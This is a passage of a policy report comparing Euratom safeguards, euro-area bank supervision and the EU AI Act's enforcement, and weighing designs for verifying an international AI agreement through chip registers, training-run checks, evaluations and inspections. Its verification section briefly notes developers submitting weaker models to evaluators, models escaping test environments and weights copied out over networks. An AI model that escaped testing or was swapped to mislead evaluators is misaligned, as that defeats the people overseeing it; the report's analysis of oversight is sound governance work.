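Local interests may also influence AI enforcement less than they influence bank supervision. Banks often employ and lend to people in the country that supervises them. Most leading AI developers are based outside the EU, so many national authorities would have little reason to protect them. The temptation to protect them should be strongest in the few countries with a large developer of their own or the European headquarters of a foreign one. The comparison with banks is closer for smaller AI systems, whose providers may be important local employers.

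The ECB's arrival also changed several things at once, including who led the teams, how they reviewed banks' models and how much they knew about banks abroad. Copying the mixed teams without these other changes might not produce the same results.

### What does the AI Act do about differences?

The AI Act has several tools for making national supervision more uniform. They are best suited to disagreements about what a rule means.

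The AI Board has one representative from each member state, appointed for a renewable three-year term. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* explains that the Board has a permanent subgroup where market surveillance and notifying authorities can compare their work, and another for matters related to notified bodies. If Finland and Austria disagreed about how much human oversight a hiring tool needs, their officials could use the first subgroup to look for a common answer.

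The Board cannot impose that answer because, as Marcelin notes, it can only advise and coordinate, whereas the European Data Protection Board can settle disputes by a binding vote. Regular contact may still help. Novelli and colleagues cite research suggesting that national agencies apply EU rules more uniformly when they work closely with their EU counterparts.

Commission guidelines can settle more detailed questions, such as when a change to a high-risk system is large enough to require a new assessment. Suppose a provider retrains a hiring tool on a customer's old recruitment records. One authority might call this a routine update, while another might call it a new product. Novelli and colleagues argue that ordinary retraining should not count as a substantial change, but that using particularly biased data or removing safety features should. Guidelines would not bind the courts, but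 an authority would need a good reason to ignore them.

Harmonised standards, which are official technical standards for the whole EU, can go further by telling providers how to meet a requirement. A standard for hiring tools could specify how many pairs of CVs to test and how large a difference between age groups is acceptable. Two authorities that ran the test would then judge the result the same way. But standards are voluntary, so a provider could use another method, and each authority would have to decide whether that method was good enough.

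Guidelines and standards cannot make an authority carry out a test. An authority that lacks expertise can ask the scientific panel for help, but the Act offers much less against authorities that protect local firms. The Commission's review of disputed bans can correct an authority that is too strict, but not one that never bans anything. In that case, another country's authority would have to act, or the Commission would have to sue the state for failing to enforce the law. A lawsuit works best against a clear failure, such as a state having no authority at all. It would be much harder to prove that an authority had been a little too generous to one employer.

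The Act makes the Commission the only supervisor of general-purpose models, which avoids differences between national supervisors. The Commission could still treat developers unequally, for example by being more cautious with an American company during trade talks or more lenient with a European one that it hoped would grow.

### Is it better to be wrong in different ways?

A single supervisor can make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose any authority has a 20% chance of choosing a poor test for hiring tools. If one office chooses for all 27 member states, there is a 20% chance that every state will use a poor test. If each state chooses independently, about five will probably use one.

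The average number of states with a poor test is the same in both cases, at 5.4. But when states use different tests, someone may notice the mistake. If Finland tests tools with pairs of CVs and finds faults in a third of the tools, while Austria checks only documents and finds none, Austria has a reason to look again. If every state checked only documents, regulators would take the lack of faults as evidence that the tools were sound.

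Supporters of the American system also argue that competition between state and federal regulators helps them learn from each other, and that a bank's freedom to leave an unreasonable regulator discourages needless rules.

These arguments are strongest when a mistake harms people mainly in the country that made it. They are much weaker for a model that could help criminals attack computers anywhere. If each of 27 authorities independently had a 20% chance of using a poor test, the chance that at least one would do so is:

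1 − 0.8²⁷ ≈ 99.8%

A developer that could choose its supervisor would need to find only one weak authority to release a dangerous model worldwide. Uniform supervision is therefore more valuable for such models than for hiring tools, even at the risk of making the same mistake everywhere.

Authorities also learn little from variation unless they record their cases in the same way and share the results. The AI Board could test consistency directly, without waiting for years of cases, by sending several authorities the same hiring tool with a known fault. Euratom's trainee inspectors do a similar exercise when they measure samples whose contents their instructors already know. If some authorities missed the fault, they would need better methods or more training. If they all found it but disagreed about whether it broke the law, they would need clearer guidelines. To test for local favouritism,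 the Board could tell half of the authorities that the tool came from a firm in their own country.

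## What have national governments resisted?

Governments have accepted central enforcement against private firms more readily than inside their own armies, police forces and courts. In the Euratom negotiations of 1955 to 1957 and again in the 2026 talks on the AI Office, they gave the central enforcer broad powers but kept exceptions for the work closest to the state. A government can also formally accept a power and then prevent its use.

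### Why did six states accept inspectors?

Euratom's founders were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Occupation rules barred West Germany from any significant nuclear work until 1955, when the agreements that restored its sovereignty lifted the ban. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had promised not to make atomic weapons on German territory, but he qualified the promise with a legal doctrine that can release a state from an obligation when circumstances change (Skogmar, 1999, *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957*).

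Inspections offered a firmer guarantee against a secret German weapons programme. The European Parliament's working paper *The European Parliament and the Euratom Treaty* (2002) presumes that safeguards were partly meant to prevent such a programme. Inspectors check material against its declared use, so Germany would have had to announce a weapons programme or risk discovery.

Fuel was another reason. The United States had uranium enrichment plants that used about 12% of the country's electricity in 1956, and it kept the technology secret. In late 1954 France asked Britain for help building its own plant. Britain was interested but had to refuse in February 1955 because the Americans objected. Anyone in western Europe who wanted enriched fuel would therefore need American goodwill.

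In May 1956 the State Department told its diplomats that the United States could deal directly with Euratom only if Euratom had effective authority over nuclear fuel, particularly for safeguards. According to Skogmar, this was the only condition the Americans set for cooperation.

Without Euratom inspections, nuclear material supplied by the United States would still have been inspected, because the United States sent its own inspectors under its agreements with individual countries. Jean Monnet, the French official behind the Euratom idea, told American officials in April 1956 that Euratom should do the inspecting itself. The United States agreed in its later cooperation agreement with Euratom, a concession it made to nobody else. German and Belgian companies probably found inspectors from a common European body easier to accept than American ones.

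The six also doubted that each could build a nuclear industry alone. France's programme was about a tenth the size of Britain's and a hundredth the size of America's. Germany had lost ten years and had no uranium. Many politicians expected an energy shortage and feared dependence on oil from the Middle East, so a shared programme looked attractive.

Euratom might have failed on its own. France cared most about Euratom, and West Germany about the common market. O'Driscoll (2002), in *The origins and early history of Euratom, 1955-1968*, describes the pairing of the two projects as a tactic to win over a sceptical France and bind West Germany within a controlled nuclear framework. The inspectors were one part of a much larger bargain, and it is impossible to know how many of the six founding states would have accepted them separately.

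### What did France secure?

France would accept Euratom only if it could continue its nuclear weapons research without any supervision, according to CVCE, a digital archive on European integration. Its government was already preparing to build a bomb, having permitted secret studies at the end of 1954 and set aside secret funds in May 1955.

The negotiators first tried a moratorium, under which members would make no nuclear weapons for several years. The French government read this narrowly, as a promise not to test a weapon for four or five years. France could not have had one ready before then. With that assurance, its parliament backed Euratom in July 1956 by 332 votes to 181.

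Germany wanted inspectors to cover every nuclear activity in the six countries, including the French military programme. When Adenauer met the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, in November 1956, at the height of the Suez crisis, he accepted that France could continue research leading to a nuclear explosion after four years. The negotiators later agreed to exempt the defence sector from inspections altogether. Mollet in turn accepted exceptions to Euratom's monopoly on nuclear supplies and promised to complete the common market treaty at the same time.

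As a result, inspectors could see the whole German nuclear industry but only the civil part of the French one, and France decided what counted as civil.

Article 84 of the treaty contains the exception. As Handrlica (2018), in *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional*, quotes it, safeguards may not extend to materials "intended to meet defence requirements" in two situations:

- while someone is specially processing them for that purpose;
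- after that processing, when they are in a military establishment under an operational plan.

The exception applies to specific material, not to a whole country or company. Suppose a French plant separates 100 kg of plutonium from spent fuel and the government sends 20 kg to a weapons workshop. Inspectors can check the full 100 kg at the plant and the 80 kg that remains in civil use. They can no longer track the other 20 kg once the special processing begins.

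Some people have questioned whether inspections in nuclear-weapon states are worth the money. The European Parliament's 2002 paper noted that over 70% of safeguards resources went to the reprocessing plants at Sellafield and La Hague, although Britain and France both had military stocks that Euratom inspectors could not check. A government that wanted more plutonium for weapons could declare it to be for military use. But inspections still guard against theft and careless operators, and foreign suppliers want evidence that their uranium stays in civil use.

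The military exception has also grown. The exception in Article 84 covers only safeguards, and when France tested bombs in the Sahara in the early 1960s, it followed the treaty's health and safety procedure for dangerous experiments. In 2005, however, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about a British naval training reactor that none of the treaty applies to military uses. In a passage that Handrlica reproduces, the Court found that the negotiators had disagreed about military uses and left the question open.

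### The powers nobody used

Euratom's founders gave it powers well beyond inspection. A Supply Agency was to control the civil market in nuclear material, and Euratom was to own all special fissile material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, outside the defence sector. Handrlica lists several powers that exist in law but have not been used in practice.

| Power in the treaty | Article | What happened |
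|---|---|---|
| Found a nuclear university | 9 | Nobody founded one |
| Buy material produced in the member states before anyone else | 57 | The Agency never used this option |
| Act as the only buyer of imported material | 64 | Users make their own deals under a simpler procedure |
| Recommend changes to mining taxes and rules | 71 | The Commission made no recommendations |
| Build up commercial and emergency stocks | 72 | Nobody built them up |

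He says the powers went unused because governments preferred national programmes and certain member states were hostile. The weakness began in the negotiations. Franz Josef Strauss, Germany's minister for atomic affairs, opposed common ownership of nuclear fuel as a threat to free enterprise. Adenauer accepted it in February 1957, but only with a clause that gave companies unlimited use of the material.

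France resisted the Supply Agency more openly. According to the European Parliament's paper, France sometimes largely ignored the Agency and considered itself exempt from most supply rules. The Commission took France to court and won in 1971. The judges held that powers states have given the Community do not lapse through disuse, and that only an express treaty provision can return them to the states.

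The Agency remained largely inactive even after the victory in court. The treaty required the Council to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years, but the Council did neither, and the Commission never sued it for failing to act. By about 2002 the Agency had apparently spent none of its capital in some 35 years, although it had begun to limit imports of Russian material, with the Court's support.

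The Euratom treaty provides for common limits on radiation exposure, but when the European Parliament's paper was written, there was still no Euratom law on reactor safety. The paper suggests that governments also feared such a law would bring foreign inspectors into sensitive plants, as safeguards had done. It describes this fear as misplaced because national regulators could apply the law themselves. The EU adopted a directive on reactor safety in 2009 and left inspections to national regulators.

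Euratom's safeguards most likely succeeded where its supply powers failed because the United States would not supply fuel without safeguards. A government that obstructed inspectors would therefore have hurt its own industry. By contrast, no foreign government insisted that Euratom buy uranium on behalf of French or German companies. Cheap oil also removed the fear of an energy shortage, and with it a reason to pool supplies.

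Wolf's *Euratom, the European Court of Justice, and the Limits of Nuclear Integration* (2011) explains that the Euratom treaty has never changed in substance because governments disagree so strongly about nuclear energy. It cites a survey in which 75% of Austrians saw nuclear energy more as a risk than a benefit, compared with 32% of Czechs. This disagreement also protects the inspectors' treaty powers, because a government that wanted to weaken them would need every other member state to agree.

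### What did governments say about the AI Office?

The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects the written comments that 21 of the 27 governments made in February 2026 on a draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI. These were negotiating positions. Germany called its views preliminary, Estonia called its own "initial thoughts", and France reserved its position on all the articles about the AI Office's new powers.

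The draft already gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for AI systems made by the developer of the underlying model, and for systems in very large platforms. The only exceptions were for regulated products and critical infrastructure. None of the comments on this article proposed taking responsibility for general-purpose models themselves away from the Commission.

Austria objected most strongly, arguing that supervisors of AI in policing, migration, border control and the courts learn a lot about how those bodies work, so they must be independent and national. It said the AI Office could not qualify because it is not independent of political functions. Austria also pointed out that a police force might develop both a model and a system for its own use, which would put the police directly under the AI Office. It wanted national authorities to enforce the Act's bans as well, because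 the bans protect fundamental rights.

The Netherlands had a similar concern about AI Office officials investigating on government premises. It also warned that if the AI Office decided not to pursue a case, national authorities could not step in, even if they suspected a breach.

Germany's main concern was that the AI Office might displace existing sector regulators, especially in finance. It did support a central role for the Office over very large platforms and over systems from developers of models with systemic risk. But it thought it arbitrary to assign supervisors by who had made the model instead of by how risky the system was. For example, two banks could use equally risky credit-scoring tools whose providers answered to different authorities.

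Estonia asked why national authorities would not be enough, said that exclusive powers restricted member states' sovereignty, and proposed limiting those powers to cases with cross-border aspects.

Ireland wanted to keep the country-of-origin principle, under which the authority in the country where a company is established takes the lead. For AI in very large platforms, it proposed that the AI Office should act only if that authority had not. It also urged the EU to wait for evidence that the similar division of work under the Digital Services Act had succeeded. Many large technology companies have their European base in Ireland, so it had more at stake than most member states.

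Poland acknowledged the technical and organisational advantages of central supervision but was worried about public-sector data. An investigation of an AI system in a health service or tax office could give investigators access to records on millions of people, so Poland wanted national authorities to take part and wanted rules to prevent the AI Office from identifying individuals.

The AI Office could ask national authorities for help with its investigations, and Sweden was concerned that a large request might take staff away from their own cases. Sweden wanted them to be able to refuse under clear conditions, as they already can when another country asks for help with product inspections.

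Spain did not object to the main rule. It suggested two changes to other provisions, calling both desirable but not red lines. It wanted safeguards for the Commission's independence if the Commission was both to assess high-risk systems before sale and to supervise them afterwards. It also wanted the AI Office to share the results of investigations by outside experts.

### Which objections changed the law?

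The table compares the requests with the final text of Articles 75 and 75a, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July.

| Request | Government | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AI in policing, border control and justice national | Austria, Netherlands | Exception, with gaps |
| Keep financial regulators in charge of AI in finance | Germany | Exception for systems that financial institutions provide |
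| Involve national authorities in cases about public-sector AI | Poland | The national authority must assist |
| Let national authorities raise concerns themselves | Slovakia | They can ask the AI Office to act, and it must reply |
| Require the AI Office to consult national authorities | Austria | It must consult them "where appropriate" |
| Explain how national authorities will learn of serious incidents | Portugal | The AI Office must pass on the information |
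| Share outside experts' findings | Spain | The AI Office must share them |
| Limit exclusive powers to cross-border cases | Estonia | No change |
| Let the home country act first on very large platforms | Ireland | No change |
| Allow authorities to refuse requests for help | Sweden | No change |
| Keep enforcement of the bans national | Austria | No change |
| Add rules against identifying people in public data | Poland | No specific rule |

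Some of the successes were partial. The exception for justice does not cover AI meant to influence elections, although Austria had asked to keep democratic processes under national supervision too. The exception for police and border authorities refers to the wrong paragraph of the Act and may not work as intended. The national authority must assist in cases about public-sector AI, but it has no veto. The AI Office must now give reasons if it declines a case, but the national authority still cannot take over the case, so the gap that worried the Netherlands remains.

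Spain got most of what it wanted. The draft had allowed the Commission to assign pre-sale assessments to outside bodies, and the final text requires it to do so. Spain, which accepted the main rule and asked for modest changes, did at least as well as the governments that opposed the rule.

A comment that matches the final text did not necessarily cause the change. The European Parliament also negotiated the text, and the European Central Bank's opinion may have helped the case for financial supervisors.

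With that caution, states seem to defend their coercive institutions hardest. Austria said it could not support central supervision of police and border authorities, and the Netherlands spoke of an infringement of national competences. Their next priority seems to be protecting existing regulators, particularly in finance. Broad appeals to sovereignty or the country-of-origin principle achieved much less, though they raised larger questions.

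Other governments could accept an exception for police systems with little loss, whereas Estonia's proposal would have changed the whole arrangement. The final text may therefore show which concessions were easy to grant as much as which ones governments wanted most. But Euratom, like the language of the 2026 comments, suggests that governments care most about keeping control of security matters. France was ready to open its civil plants to inspectors but would have given up the treaty to keep them out of its weapons programme.

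Voting rules also affected the outcome. The Council adopts laws like the Omnibus by qualified majority, and opponents can block one only if they include at least four states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The seven governments with the main objections (Austria, Estonia, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) represent about 165 million of the EU's 450 million people:

165 ÷ 450 ≈ 37%

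Together, these governments had barely enough votes to block the law. Without Germany's 84 million people, their share of the EU population falls to 18%, too little to block it. Germany supported much of the plan, so the others had a strong reason to settle for exceptions.

### How far can the EU centralise enforcement?

The EU can act only where its treaties give it power. Euratom's inspectors get their powers directly from a treaty, so those powers are hard to extend or remove. The AI Office's powers come from an ordinary regulation. The Omnibus became law eight months after the Commission proposed it in November 2025, without the consent of every government. Another majority could shrink the AI Office's role just as quickly.

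The principle of subsidiarity sets a second limit. Where the EU shares a power with its member states, it should act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can do it better. Under a related principle, proportionality, the EU must not go further than necessary. National parliaments can object to a proposal within eight weeks. Each country has two votes, and if objections reach a third of the 54 votes, the Commission must normally reconsider the proposal.

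Estonia relied on both principles. Its argument is strongest for a purely local system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about Estonian taxes in Estonian, and much weaker for a chatbot sold across the EU. The AI Office supervises even the local chatbot if its developer also made the model. A legal challenge would probably fail in either case, because the Court of Justice gives lawmakers wide discretion on subsidiarity and does not appear to have annulled an EU law on that ground.

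The legal basis of the AI Act sets a third limit. The Omnibus rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to make the internal market work better. Such rules can also protect health and safety, but they must genuinely remove barriers to trade or distortions of competition. In 2000 the Court annulled a directive banning tobacco advertising because parts of the ban did neither.

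This basis suits rules for products such as hiring tools, since 27 different national laws would make those products harder to sell. It is a weaker basis for a power to inspect AI that nobody intends to sell. Poland raised a related concern about access to public institutions in areas that single-market rules don't cover.

### Where does national security begin?

The EU treaties leave national security to each member state alone, so the AI Act excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor.

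The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells software that finds vehicles in drone images and only the army uses it, the Act does not apply. If the company also sells it to the police for tracking stolen cars, that use comes under the Act. The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer cannot remove a model on the open market from the Commission's supervision by selling a copy to a defence ministry.

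Euratom's exception applies to nuclear material once it enters military processing, and inspectors can weigh the material until then. The AI Act's exclusion depends on what a system is for, which is harder to check. If twenty kilograms of plutonium go into a weapon, the civil stock shrinks by that amount, but a company can copy a model for military use and keep the original. A government could also describe a system as a national security tool before any supervisor had seen it. The Court can review such a claim, but it would have little technical evidence unless the government supplied it.

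### Would an independent agency be better?

Austria has complained that the AI Office is not independent. The obvious remedy is a separate agency, but EU law makes it hard to create one.

The difficulty goes back to the Court's 1958 ruling in a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers for scrap metal. Meroni challenged the charges and won. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it has itself, and must supervise their use. It may not delegate wide discretion to make policy.

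The Meroni doctrine has since become less strict. In 2014 the Court allowed the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, because the law set detailed conditions for a ban. An AI agency could probably collect documents, run tests and fine companies under precise rules. Its legal position would be weaker if it had to decide how much risk from a new model society should accept, since that is partly a political choice.

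The doctrine matters much less for the AI Office because the Office is part of the Commission. When the Office orders a company to withdraw an AI system, the Commission is using its own power rather than delegating it to an outside body. Lawmakers can therefore give the Office more discretion than they could safely give an agency. The drawback is the political exposure that Austria criticised.

The Meroni doctrine could still matter when the Commission gives work to outside bodies. Under Article 75, private notified bodies assess some high-risk systems on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the work at once if they do it badly, which fits the doctrine well.

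### Delay and underfunding

Open resistance leaves a record. France argued its case over the Supply Agency in court, and Estonia put its objections in writing. Judges or other governments could answer these arguments, and the results were public.

Resistance through delay is harder to recognise. By June 2026, only nine member states had named both kinds of authority that the AI Act required by August 2025. The other governments may have had innocent reasons, such as an election or a dispute between ministries. But their delay suited opponents of the Act's high-risk rules, because it became one of the official reasons for postponing them.

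Germany also suggested extending the deadline for national authorities, or making the Commission wait before starting infringement proceedings against states that missed it. Council of the EU records show that Ireland asked for further consideration of the idea. The final law left the deadline unchanged. The late states have still had much of the benefit of a pause, since the Commission has apparently not yet acted against them.

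Governments can also resist quietly by underfunding enforcement. A government can name an authority on time and give it every power in the Act, but pay for only three inspectors. The Act requires adequate resources but sets no minimum staff or budget, so a court would find it harder to rule against a government for underfunding an authority than for failing to name one.

Governments can restrain the AI Office in the same way. The Omnibus added a binding rule that the Office must receive adequate resources, but the rule applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", in which the member states and the Parliament set the EU's spending. Euratom's research depended on governments too, because each programme needed their unanimous approval. After the second programme ended in 1967, they took six years to agree on a third.

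A small budget does not prove bad faith. Sweden openly warned that it might not have enough staff to help the AI Office, and a government that wanted to obstruct the Office would have had little reason to say so. Comparing how a government treats different tasks would give better evidence of its motives. The Act requires each state to report every two years on its authorities' money and staff, and to set up a regulatory sandbox, where firms can try out new AI under supervision. If a government staffed its sandbox quickly but left inspectors' posts empty for years, a general shortage of money would be a poor explanation.

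## Which arrangement would suit the verification of an AI agreement?

In Europe, an AI agreement would probably work best if one regional office tested the models and led mixed teams that inspected the data centres. Few people can test a frontier model well, so it makes sense to put them in one office. Data centres are spread across many countries, and inspectors need local officials, and sometimes the police, to get into one quickly. Neither Euratom nor the AI Act combines testing and inspection in this way, and the AI Act gives nobody the job of verifying a treaty.

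### What would inspectors check?

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement begin with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where AI chips are.

One of the eight is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. States would have to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's location and its chips' serial numbers, and states would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice before moving chips.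 A broken chip would count as a working one until officials had certified its destruction.

Counting chips is simple. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the steps for American export controls. The owner first uploads its records. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers in the building with those on file, take photographs of the equipment that record the time and place, and report any discrepancies. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, such visits could start immediately, with security cameras to show that the chips are not moved.

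Large training runs are harder to check, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Four of the eight proposals would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest limit and would also require written approval for any run above 10²² operations, which 16 H100s could complete in about a week. Inspectors at the site would first read the training code to check that it used only approved methods.

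Other methods check a run while it is under way or afterwards. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work on another computer and compare the results. They could also record the data that passes in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) discusses this second method. Neither method finds undeclared computers.

Model evaluations test what a finished model can do. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that a developer could try to submit a weaker model for the test. Inspectors would therefore have to establish which model they were testing before they could rely on the result.

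The security of model weights matters because a limit on training achieves little if a rival can steal a finished model. Inspectors could check who can copy the weights and which connections leave the building. But inspectors might also take a copy themselves, so the draft treaty forbids them to remove data or storage devices from a training site.

Incidents include thefts, escapes from test environments and the discovery of forbidden runs. Under the draft treaty, a state that discovered a forbidden run would have to halt and report it. Someone would then have to check that the report was complete.

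Some agreements might also restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, both of which make violations easier to find. Interviews and intelligence work would probably reveal more about research than visits to data centres.

### Three designs

Under a design based on Euratom, regional inspectors would do all the work and could enter any declared site at any time, as Article 81 of the Euratom Treaty allows for nuclear plants. Under a split based on the AI Act, a regional office would supervise the models, and national authorities would supervise the buildings and chips. In a mixed team, national officials would work under a regional lead from another country, as in the supervision of large euro-area banks.

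| Task | Regional inspectors | Split | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Regional inspectors count | National authorities count | Both count together |
| Large training runs | Regional inspectors approve and monitor runs on site | Regional office works from records and remote access | Team monitors on site, regional analysts study the data |
| Model evaluations | Regional laboratory | Regional office | Regional evaluators, with national specialists where needed |
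| Security of weights | Regional inspectors | Regional office checks the developer, national cyber agency checks the site | Both check the site together |
| Incidents | Firms report to the regional body | Reports go to the office or a national authority, depending on the cause | Firms report to the team's lead, who tells the host state |

The next table shows which design seems likely to do best on each test, and why. These are judgements based on the record of nuclear, digital and banking supervision, because nobody has tried any of the three designs on an AI agreement.

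| Task | Speed | Expertise | Uniformity | National resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Mixed: some staff live near the site | Little difference: counting needs no AI specialists | Regional: one method everywhere | Mixed: the host state has a role |
| Large training runs | Regional or mixed: no case to hand over | Regional: one team sees every run | Regional: one reading of the limit | Split: national officials control entry |
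| Model evaluations | Regional or split: one test serves all states | Regional or split: evaluators are scarce | Regional or split: same tests for all | Little difference: states already accept the AI Office's role |
| Security of weights | Mixed: national agencies can react at once | Mixed: those agencies know about foreign spies | Regional: one standard | Split: agencies keep their secrets |
| Incidents | Regional: one address for reports | Mixed: the cause and the damage need different specialists | Regional: one definition | Mixed: the host state learns of attacks early |

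Splitting enforcement between two authorities would work particularly poorly for checking training runs. A hiring tool and the model behind it can come from different companies, so a different authority can supervise each. Checking a training run requires both access to the building where the model is being trained and an understanding of the model. If one authority had the access and another had the expertise, neither could decide the case alone.

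Regional inspectors would avoid that problem, but they would need national help to find undeclared sites. National bodies hold most electricity records, building permits and customs files, and a government that had no part in the inspections might be slow to search them.

National members of a mixed team may want to protect a local employer, and governments may send too few people, as several did to the banking teams. The regional body should therefore choose the team's lead, and most members should come from outside the host state. A mixed team adds little to model evaluations, which a regional office could do with its own staff.

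### Two inspectorates in the same plants

An AI agreement would probably have a global inspectorate as well, and Europe's nuclear plants show how two sets of inspectors can get in each other's way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Seven of those states belonged to Euratom and already had the Commission's inspectors. In April 1973 they signed an agreement, usually known as INFCIRC/193, on how both sets of inspectors could work in the same plants (IAEA, *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark*, 1973).

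Under the agreement, Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps the accounts and sends the IAEA monthly updates. The IAEA verifies Euratom's findings, partly through its own measurements, but must take "due account" of how well Euratom's system works. IAEA inspectors attend some of Euratom's inspections and, where that is enough for their purposes, simply watch. The parties promised to avoid unnecessary duplication.

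Euratom and the IAEA still duplicated a lot of work. At some plants, IAEA inspectors watched Euratom inspectors do a job that one person could have done, and at others they worked as a joint team. In 1990 each organisation probably took more than 300 samples for analysis, about twice as many as they needed between them, according to Thorstensen and Chitumbo in *Safeguards in the European Union*. Both were also developing their own video surveillance systems.

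In April 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom agreed on a "New Partnership Approach". Its main principle was "one job, one person", meaning that one inspector does each task and quality checks allow both organisations to use the result. They also agreed to share laboratories, training and research, and to replace some visits with cameras and other equipment.

| Place | IAEA person-days a year before | After |
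|---|---|---|
| A uranium fuel factory in Germany | 450 | 65 |
| A factory for mixed uranium and plutonium fuel | About 410 | 290 (in 1993) |
| All states under the 1973 agreement | About 3,000 | About 1,200 |

The closure of two large plants explains part of the fall in the total. The figures for individual factories are better evidence, although Thorstensen and Chitumbo, who both worked for the IAEA, described the older arrangements at those factories as extreme cases. The table also counts only the IAEA's time, so it would not show any work that moved to Euratom.

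A further reduction followed in 2010. According to the IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010), the agency can use lighter and more flexible checks once it is confident that all of a state's nuclear activities are peaceful.

Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, told the agency's board in June 1992 that its members would accept a genuine partnership with Euratom but not the delegation of the agency's tasks to it. The IAEA had to have all the information it needed and reach its own conclusions.

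### What could a global AI inspectorate accept?

A global AI inspectorate could apply Blix's rule. It could accept the regional body's chip register, camera footage and inspection records, provided it had approved the methods and could see the originals. It would have to choose some checks itself, without telling the regional body in advance.

Random samples would keep that work small. Suppose the register lists 10,000 chips at one site and 500 of them, or 5%, are missing. A global inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance that at least one is missing is:

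1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If only 100 chips, or 1%, were missing, the chance would fall to about 45%, and the inspector would need to check about 300 chips to get back to 95%. This method finds chips that have left the building. To find chips that the owner never declared, the inspector would pick racks at random and look up their chips' serial numbers in the register.

For model evaluations, the global inspectorate should write some of the questions itself, because a region that wanted its own developers to pass could choose easy ones. The two bodies could still share equipment. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that rival states have all checked, where they could run tests without exposing each other's secrets. It considers such a system possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. A regional body could host the data centre, much as the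 Commission's laboratories analyse nuclear samples.

The global inspectorate should also look for undeclared sites independently, since a regional authority might not want to find them. The EU could hardly object in principle, because it told the IAEA's board in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that credible assurance must cover undeclared nuclear material and activities as well as declared material.

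MIRI's draft treaty leaves little room for a regional body. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council. Inspectors representing those two countries would approve each monitored training run in person, including runs in Europe. European governments might prefer their own inspectors for the daily work, as the founders of Euratom did. But the United States and China would accept that only if they could check the results themselves.

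A regional layer would not solve every problem of a global agreement. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that enforcement is difficult during geopolitical tensions, that AI moves faster than diplomacy, and that industry may capture its regulators. European courts could force a company in Portugal to admit inspectors, but they could not settle a dispute between the United States and China.

### Uranium can be weighed, but models can be copied

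Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), no comparable method can yet detect in advance what harm an AI system might do.

A copied model, unlike stolen uranium, leaves no gap behind, and copying is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one disk. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

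(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could likewise stop a truck full of chips, but someone could still send a model out over the network.

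Euratom's inspectors can reach all the civil nuclear material in the member states, but most leading AI developers are outside the EU. A European inspectorate would see their European data centres and little of what they do in their home countries. It could verify that Europe was keeping an agreement, but not that the United States or China was.

The AI Act's purpose also makes it a poor fit for verifying a treaty. The Act governs what companies may sell or use in the EU, whereas a treaty would limit what states allow on their territory. A company that managed the risks properly could comply with the Act while training a model large enough to break a treaty's limit. The Euratom Treaty makes the Commission responsible for safeguards commitments to other countries, but the AI Act has no such clause.

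The AI Act mostly exempts research before release, though a treaty would need to cover it. The Act also excludes systems used only for national security, so inspectors might never visit a military data centre. Rivals would probably worry most about such sites. The EU would therefore need a new law or treaty, whichever of the three designs it chose.

Supporters of inspections have a good reply to the first of these problems. Inspectors do not have to weigh a model if they can count the chips that trained it. Chips are physical objects, and they come from a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC alone makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory they need. Large data centres are also few. They cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s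 draw.

Sites of that size are hard to miss because their cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. A state that tried hard might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 H100s for reliable detection rests on a single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

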